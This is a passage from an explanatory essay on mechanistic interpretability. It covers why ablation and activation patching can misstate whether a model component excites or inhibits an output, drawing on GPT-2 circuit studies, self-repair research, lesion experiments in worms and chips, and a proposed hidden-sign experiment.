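The sign of a weight shows the direct effect of one connection, but not a component's effect on the output for a real text, because the component's signal can reach the output by many routes. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A signal from a head in the sixth layer can skip each later layer along the residual stream or pass through one of that layer's heads. That gives 13⁶ routes, nearly five million, before counting any that use the MLP layers. Some routes raise a given logit and others lower it, by amounts that depend on where the heads attend in that text. Ablation measures their combined effect in a single run.

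The sign of that combined effect can change with the value that replaces the activation, the output the experimenter measures, the run in which the replacement happens, and whether later components are free to respond.

### The baseline

Zero ablation and mean ablation of the same unit can give opposite signs. For example, if a ReLU unit has an activation of 0.5, a mean activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of +1 to a logit, zero ablation lowers the logit by 0.5 and mean ablation raises it by 1.5.

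Dividing the change in the logit by the change in activation removes the disagreement, since −0.5/−0.5 and 1.5/1.5 both equal 1. If later units respond nonlinearly, this ratio also varies with the baseline, but it is still a better guide to sign than the raw change.

Researchers have not settled on one baseline. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that some projects use zeros, some use averages, and others use activations from another input, partly because zeros and averages may be unlike anything the model normally produces. The average also depends on which texts go into it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names when one of them occurs twice, and took its averages from sentences with three different names. Averages from the original sentences would have preserved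 the information that a name was repeated, which the model needs for the task.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these baselines on a common scale. They paired true statements with false ones that differed only in the claimed fact, and recorded a neuron's activation on each. Let *m* be the midpoint of the two activations, and let Δ be the activation on the partner statement minus the activation on the current one. Replacing the current activation with *v* then gives a "dose" of

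λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's activation.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, and its average over the dataset is 2.4. On the true statement, mean ablation gives a dose of 0.4, which removes part of the signal. Zero ablation gives −2, which goes beyond a full swap. For another pair, with activations of 2.2 and 1.8, the same average gives a dose of +2. Mean ablation then doubles the signal the experimenter meant to remove, so its effect on the output will tend to have the wrong sign. Ahmad and colleagues found that the dose varies from pair to pair in real models, and that pairs with a small difference between true and false can get very large doses.

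### The measured output

Ablating a neuron can raise a token's probability while lowering its logit. The neuron in the previous section promotes "cat" but promotes "dog" more. Removing it lowers the "cat" logit relative to "fish" and raises it relative to "dog". It also raises the probability of "cat", because the "dog" logit falls further.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally trust the difference between two logits most as a measure of a patch's effect. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component tends to shift a logit difference by a similar amount regardless of what the other components output. Its effect on a probability depends much more on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point in one case and by 40 in another.

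However, an intervention can also raise the logit difference by damaging the model. If the wrong answer's logit is 4 higher than the right answer's and the intervention makes them equal, the difference rises from −4 to 0. This looks like strong support for the right answer, although the model has only stopped favoring the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

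A component can also raise a logit difference by suppressing the wrong answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that replacing the output of an attention head that suppresses tokens lowered the logit difference by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59 in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, respectively. The head's net influence on the measured behaviour is therefore positive, even though it inhibits some tokens.

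The way researchers average their results can also reverse a sign. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to count a letter in a word, and the models did about as badly as random guessing. The researchers patched activations between prompts with different correct counts, and scored a component as negative if it moved the model away from the right answer. They concluded that the early and middle layers often contain the correct count, and that a few components near the end, mainly MLP layers, suppress it.

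When the researchers averaged a component's scores, they weighted each score by its absolute value so that many scores near zero would not hide a few strong ones. As a result, a component with a negative average may have helped at most positions. For example, if a component has ten scores of +0.1 and one of −0.6, the ordinary average is +0.04 but the weighted average is −0.16. The researchers also followed the model's predictions from layer to layer, so their case for late suppression doesn't rest on these averages alone.

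### Breaking a good run or repairing a bad one

Patching between two prompts can go in either direction. In *noising*, the experimenter copies activations from a *corrupted* prompt into a *clean* run, in which the model gives the answer of interest, to see what breaks. In *denoising*, the experimenter copies clean activations into a corrupted run to see what recovers.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that these are different tests. In each circuit, units A and B feed into a third unit, which controls the output. The AND circuit outputs 1 only if both A and B have their clean values, while the OR circuit outputs 1 if at least one does.

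| Circuit | Corrupted A in a clean run | Clean A in a corrupted run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AND | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 0 |
| OR | Output stays at 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |

Noising therefore detects both inputs of the AND circuit and neither input of the OR circuit. Denoising does the reverse, because restoring A does not restore the AND circuit's output while B is still corrupted.

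If a circuit multiplies signals, as gated neurons do, the two directions of patching can give opposite signs. Suppose the output is *M* × *B*, where *M* is the unit under test and *B* comes from the rest of the model. In the clean run, *M* is 2 and *B* is 1, so the output is 2. In the corrupted run, *M* is 1 and *B* is −1, so the output is −1. Putting the corrupted *M* into the clean run lowers the output from 2 to 1, which suggests that the clean value of *M* raises the output. Putting the clean *M* into the corrupted run lowers the output from −1 to −2, which suggests that the clean value lowers it. Each result is correct for its own run, because *B* has opposite signs in the two runs.

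Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an *interaction*:

interaction = *Y*(all clean) − *Y*(only *M* clean) − *Y*(only *M* corrupted) + *Y*(all corrupted).

*Y* is the output in each case. The arithmetic is the same as in the double knockout of A and B in an earlier section. In the multiplication example, it gives 2 − (−2) − 1 + (−1) = 2, which is the noising effect (+1) minus the denoising effect (−1).

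The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by both kinds of effect. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in a grammar task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation was only 0.51 in the names task when the corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, and 0.15 for the same test in the larger GPT-2 medium. Noising is closer to a knockout in an intact animal, so it is the more natural way to find out what a component does during normal operation. Denoising shows whether the component's clean activation can restore the behaviour when the rest of the run is corrupted.

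### Direct and total effects in the names task

The best-studied heads with misleading effects are those involved in the names task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small prefers the correct name in 99.3% of such sentences, by an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads.

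"Interpretability in the Wild" measured heads' direct effects with *path patching*, which changes what a head sends along one chosen route and leaves its other routes alone. Three "name mover" heads attend to the correct name, "Mary", and directly raise its logit. Two "negative name movers" also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, so patching their direct route to the output increased the model's preference for the correct name.

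Another group, the "S-inhibition" heads, reduces the name movers' attention to "John", the wrong name. When the team patched this route, the logit difference fell. By inhibiting this attention, the heads have a positive influence on the right answer, much as two inhibitory connections in a row excite the final target.

Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, although they had the largest positive direct effects. Other heads then contributed more to the right answer, and Wang and colleagues called eight of them "backup name movers". An experimenter who measured only the total effect would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

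Opposite signs can also hide omissions, because the effects of leaving out components that help and components that hurt can cancel. A smaller circuit with neither the negative heads nor the backups came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the team's complete circuit was off by 0.46. Heimersheim and Nanda call this cancellation an unsolved problem. One remedy is to compare the model's predictions for all tokens, so that a change in either direction counts as an error, but this also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

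### Why a model has negative heads

One head that lowers the correct answer, head 7 in layer 10, nevertheless improves the model's predictions overall. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained why by examining the head on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

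The weights support this account. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes the head lower that token's logit more than almost any other token's. Removing everything the head does except copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions, which is unusually strong evidence for the role of a single head. The head looks harmful in the names task only because the right answer there is a copied word.

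This head also needs something to suppress. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced its output in the otherwise intact model, the logit difference rose by 1.25, so the head was hurting performance. After they ablated the name movers, replacing the same head's output lowered the difference by 0.27. The head's net influence had changed from negative to positive, even though the weights, task, baseline and metric were the same.

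Other heads reverse in the same way. One of the backups, head 2 in layer 11, lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are ablated. The combined effect of the 118 heads outside the circuit also reverses. Ablating them lowers the difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact and raises it by 1.08 if the circuit has been ablated, so ablating all 144 heads lowers the difference by less (3.68) than ablating only the circuit's 26 (4.75).

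In the same experiments, three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same total effect whether or not the name movers were present. This suggests that some "backups" were contributing all along. It doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, who chose the backups by their direct effect after the knockout and replaced activations with averages.

### Measuring self-repair

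In *self-repair*, the remaining components change within the same run in a way that offsets an ablation. Wang and colleagues suspected that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of whichever token is currently most likely.

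Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the phenomenon on general text, one attention head at a time. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Self-repair sometimes exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing a head that directly supported the correct token raised that token's logit. The total effect then has the opposite sign to the direct effect, and an experimenter relying on ablation alone would call the head inhibitory.

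Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related opposition between layers without using ablation. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, whereas unrelated contributions would give a value near zero. When the team changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. A layer's direct effect therefore overstates how much of its output survives.

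This correction appeared during the main phase of training and was absent from early versions of the models. It was also absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so it can't explain the negative and backup heads in GPT-2 small, and results from that model may not be a reliable guide to how newer models offset an ablation.

### Opposition that was there before the ablation

A fixed negative connection can produce the same measurements as "self-repair", a term that suggests a model detects damage and responds to it. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit directly, and a later neuron receives the head's output and subtracts 0.7. The head's total effect is 0.3. Ablating it removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 and Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of 0.7. That 0.7 is the amount the later neuron no longer subtracts once its input from the head is gone.

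Ahmad and colleagues tested this explanation in four models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, using true and false statements. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. The team varied the dose of the core's signal and measured how much other components contributed. If a component were a dormant backup, its contribution should stay level until the core's signal became weak enough and then rise. If it simply opposed the core, its contribution should change steadily with the dose:

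contribution = *c* + γλ.

Here *c* is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the strength and sign of the component's response to it.

Straight lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at +½ and −½ reasonably well, explaining between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which the team called "counterweights", and positive for 16.

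In the normal model, one Gemma neuron lowered the preference for the correct verdict by 2.1. As the team weakened and then reversed the core's signal, the neuron's contribution rose to +3.9. Its response to the core was negative throughout the range where the relationship is linear, but someone who saw only the two end points might conclude that the neuron had changed from inhibitory to excitatory.

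Ahmad and colleagues argue that this accounts for self-repair in general, but their evidence is narrower. They studied one task and chose components whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They also tried the names task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven acted as counterweights. The result is still a good reason to look for opposition in the intact model before calling a component a backup.

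They also found that the weights alone gave a fair prediction of which components would respond most strongly to the core, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 within each model. But their weight-based measure has no sign, so they still needed the intervention to tell counterweights from components that reinforce the core.

### Effects that pass through normalization

Normalization can offset an ablation even when no later head or neuron responds. The model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor *S* before it calculates the logits. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, the factor falls to *S*′ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head whose output goes straight to the end of the model, Rushing and Nanda derive

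change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and the head directly contributes 0.1 of it. If removing the head makes *S*/*S*′ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.1, or about +0.1, so it rises even though the head's direct contribution was positive.

Rushing and Nanda saw this happen in Pythia-160M, a small language model, when they set a head in the last attention layer to zero. The choice of baseline matters here too. On the tokens to which another head in the same model contributed most, ablating that head lowered the scaling factor 91% of the time when the replacement came from other text, 99% when it was the average, and every time when it was zero.

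They estimated that normalization might account for about 30% of self-repair, while Ahmad and colleagues estimated at most 4.5% in their experiments. The two figures come from different interventions. Removing a head's output often shrinks the residual stream, but replacing a neuron's activation with the one it would have on the opposite statement doesn't necessarily do so.

Some neurons influence the output mainly through the scaling factor. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons", which have large output weights but write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. Multiplying those weights by the unembedding therefore gives a direct effect close to zero for every token. But these neurons make the residual stream larger, which increases the scaling factor and pulls the logits closer together.

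If the factor rises by 25%, a logit gap of 4 between two tokens shrinks to 3.2. If those are the only two tokens, the more likely one's probability falls from 98.2% to 96.1%. The neuron lowers the probability of whichever token is ahead and raises the other's, so it has no fixed sign for either. Its small direct effects on individual tokens may have the opposite sign to its total effect on them. To detect such a neuron, an experimenter can ablate it twice, once with the scaling factor held at its original value and once with the factor free to change, and compare the results.

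### Known names and the default refusal

Anthropic researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku read an inhibitory link from an attribution graph and then tested it by intervention. As the previous section described, features for known entities inhibit the model's "can't answer" features, so the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about the invented Michael Batkin. A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), reports the test and describes what else acts on the "can't answer" features.

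Features that are active whenever a user asks the assistant a question excite the "can't answer" features, so the assistant declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to that excitation.

Setting features to zero would reveal only part of this circuit. The known-entity features are already inactive on the Batkin prompt, as are the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt, so removing them changes nothing. Removing a silent unit from the doubly inhibitory circuit in an earlier section had no effect for the same reason. To test the link on the Batkin prompt, the team had to switch the known-entity features on.

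Activating the known-entity features made the model stop declining to answer and say that Batkin plays chess. Suppressing the "can't answer" features or the unfamiliar-name features had the same result. The model had no facts about Batkin to retrieve, so its made-up answer is useful evidence that activating the known-entity features removed the refusal without supplying any knowledge.

The team tested the opposite change on a mistake that the model made without intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. The known-entity features were active, presumably because the model recognized his name. Suppressing them made the wrong title less likely, and strong enough suppression made the model apologize instead of answering.

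Raising and lowering the same features had opposite effects on refusal, both in the direction the graph predicted. This is much better evidence than a single ablation. A change in the answer still shows only the features' net influence, because some of the effect could travel by routes other than the "can't answer" features. Strong interventions can also push later units beyond their normal range. But suppressing the "can't answer" features directly gave the same result as activating the known-entity features, so the route in the graph is the most likely explanation.

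### Compensation in models and in animals

Self-repair and recovery from a lesion can look alike because both leave behaviour less affected than the loss of the component would suggest, but they have different causes. The surviving neurons in a lesioned worm have days to change their connections. A language model's weights stay the same during an ablation, so restoring the activation brings back exactly the original output.

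Self-repair is therefore part of how the intact model works, and researchers can study it in that model's weights and activations. By contrast, compensation in a lesioned animal may create connections that the intact animal never had. The closest equivalent in software would be to ablate a component and then continue training so that the remaining weights could adapt.

Repeatable ablation also avoids much of the uncertainty in the worm data. Rakowski and colleagues had to estimate the effect of one lesion from only four worms. In a model, an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without a component, so the difference contains no variation between individuals. They can then try other baselines on that prompt, remove a second component, or hold the later layers fixed to isolate the direct effect. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can precisely measure and change every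 part of a model, which is impossible with a brain.

Biologists can get some of these advantages by silencing a neuron temporarily, as Sordillo and Bargmann did with RIM. But they can't return an animal to exactly the same state for the next test.

A component's effect can vary from input to input, even though repeating an ablation on the same input gives exactly the same result. Rushing and Nanda's results for single heads varied widely across tokens, and all of that variation came from the model rather than from measurement error. A researcher can therefore count how often a component's effect is positive or negative and look for what the texts in each group have in common. This isn't possible with the worm study's data, which are averages over several minutes of crawling.

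## Tests on circuits whose true structure is known

Software makes ablations exactly repeatable, but a repeatable result can still lead to a wrong conclusion about a component. Researchers can find out how often this happens by applying a method to a system whose structure they can look up afterwards. They have done this with a computer chip, small artificial networks and simulated brain circuits. Only some of these tests involve excitatory or inhibitory signs, but they all help show how much researchers can infer about a system's workings from its behaviour.

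### Lesions in a chip and a game-playing network

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Commodore 64. An earlier project had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors, so they could simulate it exactly. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Disabling the transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, and stopped one or two in the remaining 385.

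Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip has transistors for Donkey Kong, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that a particular game happens to need. The usual problems with lesion data can't explain the failure, since the wiring diagram was complete, the simulation had no noise and the surviving transistors could not adapt. But the measurement, which was only whether a game started, was too crude to show whether a transistor raises or lowers anything. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation throughout.

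Fakhar and Hilgetag measured a graded outcome, the score in Space Invaders, and used the wiring to explain why cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than removing the whole neuron. In their 19-neuron network, neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input neuron −4 excites it, and its self-connection inhibits it. Without that inhibition, neuron 0 becomes more active than the other outputs, and the player stops acting. Also cutting the connection from −4 removes the excitation, and the score recovers.

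Each connection's contribution to the score therefore has the opposite sign to the connection itself. The inhibitory self-connection helps the network, and the excitatory input from −4 hurts it. The researchers found this pair by removing neurons and connections in many combinations, but they had to examine the wiring and activity to see what each connection did.

The single lesions that changed the score most also tended to change the correlations among the neurons' activities most. An experimenter could have mistaken this agreement for confirmation of a ranking that missed neuron 0.

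### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the tests that interpretability researchers use can single out one explanation of a network's behaviour. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

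For Méloux and colleagues, an explanation consists of an algorithm made of logic gates and the place in the network where each gate sits. They tested two approaches to finding one. Some researchers first look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its neurons, while others start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that match its steps.

| What they searched for | Test that each candidate had to pass | Number found |
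| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuits | Correct output on all the test data with the rest of the network removed | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | Every neuron's activation separates cleanly into the 0s and 1s of a logic gate | 45,543 |
| Locations for two candidate algorithms | Every patch changes the output as the algorithm predicts | 159 |

The first test is a large-scale ablation, and the last is activation patching, with the same swap made in the algorithm for comparison. Two binary inputs give 16 pairs of runs for each step of the algorithm, and a candidate had to match the algorithm on all of them. Many candidates passed even this complete set of patching tests.

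Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which they found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one location for an algorithm. The true numbers of interpretations are higher, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

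Harder training did not solve the problem. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, but the number stopped falling at about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search the whole network, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

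Some of these explanations differ less than one would expect from the totals. For one XOR network, the team listed all the algorithms that passed, four out of 56 candidates. The first describes XOR as "at least one input is on, and not both". The second describes it as "it is false that both are on or neither is". The neuron that stands for "at least one" in the first algorithm stands for "neither" in the second, and the neuron that stands for "not both" stands for "both". The two differ only in which activation counts as true, much as reversing a hidden unit changes which direction counts as positive. The other two algorithms are a similar pair with a redundant step. This network therefore has one basic algorithm that could be located in several places. That is still a failure to find a unique explanation, but it is milder than if the four algorithms were fundamentally different.

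Other differences do affect signs. In one circuit with 24 valid interpretations, two first-layer neurons, here called F and G, feed a second-layer neuron, H. In one interpretation, H is on unless F is on and G is off, so G can only raise H. In another, H is on only when F and G are both off, so G can only lower it. In a third, G has no effect on H. All three fit because in these interpretations G is never on while F is off, whatever the input. The second and third use the same cutoff for "on", so an experimenter could choose between them by forcing F off while G is on. The sign of the weight from G to H can be read directly, so the ambiguity is in the logical description of the network.

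In the worm search, Rakowski and colleagues took the wiring as given and varied the signs, whereas Méloux and colleagues knew every weight, including its sign, and enumerated circuits and interpretations. Their result shows that an exact fit can be weak evidence when there are many candidates and little behaviour to explain, as with XOR, which has only four cases. It doesn't show that signs are unidentifiable. None of the worm circuits fitted exactly, so Rakowski and colleagues also had to decide how much misfit to tolerate.

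One response the team discuss is to accept multiple explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the choice to one. They are more hopeful about stricter tests, in which an explanation must account for all of a network's states and justify every component it leaves out. They also recommend checking an explanation against several kinds of evidence, and acknowledge that a unique explanation may sometimes be unattainable.

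A brief literature search found no published rebuttal. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts the team's premise and examines its implications for explanations that companies file with regulators. It varies seven reasonable choices in the analysis and concludes that circuit-level evidence is not robust to them. Méloux and colleagues concede that toy networks may be unrepresentative, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

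### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Language models are too large for an exhaustive search, but researchers can extract several circuits and compare them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted three circuits per condition in each model, for a total of 75.

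Circuits from different bands contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. Connections found only in one band's circuits also helped with tokens from the other bands, which suggests that they weren't specialized. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction on the same band also gave different circuits. The team concluded that the extraction method picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections.

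The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, to check that their tests could detect a real difference. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests correctly found different circuits with different functions. This makes the negative result for token frequency more convincing.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found the opposite problem, in which one circuit combines several mechanisms. They measured how much of a model's behaviour a circuit preserves with

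faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit),

where each term is a logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. The table gives the scores of three circuits from Llama-3.1-8B. One type of prompt was an addition problem, and the other asked which object was in a particular box.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
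| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each of the first two circuits fails on the other's task, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. The circuit from the mixed prompts scores well on both, but its scores don't show that it contains two mechanisms.

The same can happen within what researchers treat as one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in a sentence, and compared 136 pairs of circuits. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other's variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. One circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

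These results don't contradict those of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Rai and colleagues also had a sequence-copying task, and all nine pairs of circuits for that task worked in both directions. Perhaps copying uses one mechanism and answering questions about boxes uses several. In both studies, comparing the circuits' connections was a poor guide. Pairs that worked in both directions had a median overlap of 0.54, compared with 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one direction. Running each circuit on the other's inputs was much more informative.

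A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on how researchers evaluate it. Many keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the extraction method rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections.

The choice of circuit can also reverse the sign of a unit's net influence. In the earlier example of A and B, A looks excitatory if the circuit leaves out B, but A's net influence in the full network is negative. A claim that a component excites or inhibits an output "in the circuit" therefore needs to be checked in the full network.

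### Recovering circuits with and without their signs

Bagherian and colleagues came closer to the worm problem, because they tried to recover the weights of their simulated circuits from behaviour alone. They trained a second network to reproduce each circuit's outputs and compared its weights with the originals:

recovery score = 2 (*W*_learned · *W*_true) / (|*W*_learned|² + |*W*_true|²).

The score is 1 if all the weights match, and −1 if they have the right sizes but all the wrong signs.

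The second network could reach scores of at least 0.9 when the team supplied the sign of each connection, but recovery failed when they withheld the signs. This happened both in a circuit with direct connections that bypassed the middle layer and in a simpler one without them.

They describe sign constraints as necessary for recovery, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Their theorem shows only that sign constraints can be sufficient, and the simulations show only that one fitting procedure failed without them. The procedure may have got stuck on poor solutions even where the data favoured the right one. This is plausible for the simpler circuit, since the outputs of such ReLU networks often determine the signs. An exhaustive search over signs could help show whether recovery failed because of the fitting procedure or because the data didn't favour the right solution.

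The team also applied the method to recordings from 14 cells of one type in the mouse retina. Biologists already had evidence that these cells receive excitation when light dims and inhibition when it brightens. The fitted networks included both pathways, plus another excitatory one that nobody had confirmed. This agreement is encouraging evidence that the method finds the right pathways, but it can't validate their signs, because the team had supplied those. The worm researchers instead assumed the connection strengths to find the signs.

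In the conference abstract *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how much neural recording a wiring diagram can replace. For each simulated "teacher" network, they gave a "student" network the same connections, but not the properties of individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. They then adjusted the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, and checked its predictions for the rest. Two of the teachers used real fruit-fly connectomes.

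Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance, but the predictions failed without the connectome. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is the number of independent patterns needed to describe it across the whole network, not on the number of neurons. If a thousand neurons mostly follow five shared patterns, a few well-chosen recordings can reveal how those patterns change.

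This is encouraging for models of the worm, whose neurons share much of their activity. But the unknowns in this test were properties of neurons, not the signs of connections, and success was judged by how well activity was predicted. Activity that follows a few patterns is easier to predict partly because many details of the network hardly affect it, and those details may include some connection signs.

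Predicting an intervention is a harder test than predicting normal activity. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes networks fitted to simulated brain circuits with two areas, A and B. In one circuit, B sends no signals back to A, so silencing B should not change how often A responds successfully to a stimulus. But a standard fitted network predicted that with B silenced, A would respond successfully on every trial. Networks with more biological detail, including separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, made much more accurate predictions. Separating the two types may have helped, but these networks also differed from the standard one in other ways.

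### An experiment with hidden signs

The most direct test of the worm method would be to take a trained network, hide the sign of every weight but keep its size, and try to recover the signs from ablations. A brief literature search found no published study that does this. Any trained network would do, because its weights already contain the correct signs. Whole circuits are harder to check. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), nobody has an established way to obtain a unique, correct circuit for a real transformer, so researchers often build artificial ones from known programs.

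The closest existing work recovers signs from a network's outputs on chosen inputs. In *Normal Alignment* (2026), an attacker tries to copy a ReLU network and already knows each neuron's incoming weights up to a common factor. Only the sign of that factor matters, so there is one unknown sign per neuron rather than one per weight. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) also reconstructs known networks from their outputs. It recovered some neurons with the signs of all their weights reversed, which it treats as an unavoidable ambiguity.

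The XOR network of Méloux and colleagues is a convenient size for the hidden-sign experiment. Its 18 weights allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible sign assignments. Training it without biases would leave only the signs of the weights unknown. A single network might be unusually easy or hard, so the experimenter should train perhaps 100 from different random starting points, half with ReLUs and half with tanh units.

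The tanh networks would serve as a check on the method. Because of the sign-flip symmetry, each has 64 sign assignments that give identical results under every zero ablation. A method that picks a single best assignment for one of these networks must be overstating what can be inferred from the data.

Six hidden units give 64 combinations of ablations, including none. In 15 of them an entire layer is missing and the output is always zero, which leaves 49 useful conditions. The experimenter would start with results from the intact network alone, then add the six single ablations, then the 15 pairs, and finally the rest of the 49 conditions, comparing what can be inferred at each stage. Each stage should use the same total number of measurements, so that the larger sets don't give better results merely because they contain more data. With 100 random inputs, testing every sign assignment in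 every condition takes about 1.3 billion runs of a tiny network, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. A second version should keep only the average output in each condition, as the worm studies reduced minutes of crawling to one fraction.

Noise should range from zero to the level in the worm data, with one or two levels in between. In the worm data, the forward fractions typically differed from their average by about 0.13, and measurement error was about 0.07. The highest noise level should therefore be about half the spread between conditions.

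For scoring, the method should list every assignment that fits within the measurement error and report only the signs they all share. The experimenter can then count how many signs it reports and how many of those are correct. Accuracy needs to be averaged separately over excitatory and inhibitory weights. If 13 of the 18 weights are negative, calling everything inhibitory gets 72% right, but only 50% on this fairer measure. Because the sizes are known, the recovery score of Bagherian and colleagues simplifies to

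recovery score = 1 − 2 × (share of the total squared weight with the wrong sign).

This barely penalizes errors on weak connections, which ablations can hardly detect anyway. The experimenter should also hold back some ablations and test whether the chosen sign assignments predict their effects. In the yeast studies, models predicted new deletions well even though some of their signs were wrong. Measuring both sign accuracy and prediction accuracy in the same networks would show how far good predictions can be trusted as evidence that the signs are correct.

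In the test described so far, the fitting model is correct except for the missing signs. The worm models had other errors too, so the experimenter should repeat the test with one deliberate error in the fitting model each time.

| Deliberate error | Problem in the worm studies |
| --- | --- |
| Change each weight's size at random by up to 30% | Contact counts are a rough guide to strength |
| Leave one hidden unit out of the fitting model | The model omitted neurons that affect AVA |
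| Use the wrong response function | Nobody had measured each neuron's response curve |
| Force all of a unit's outgoing weights to share a sign | Some neurons both excite and inhibit |
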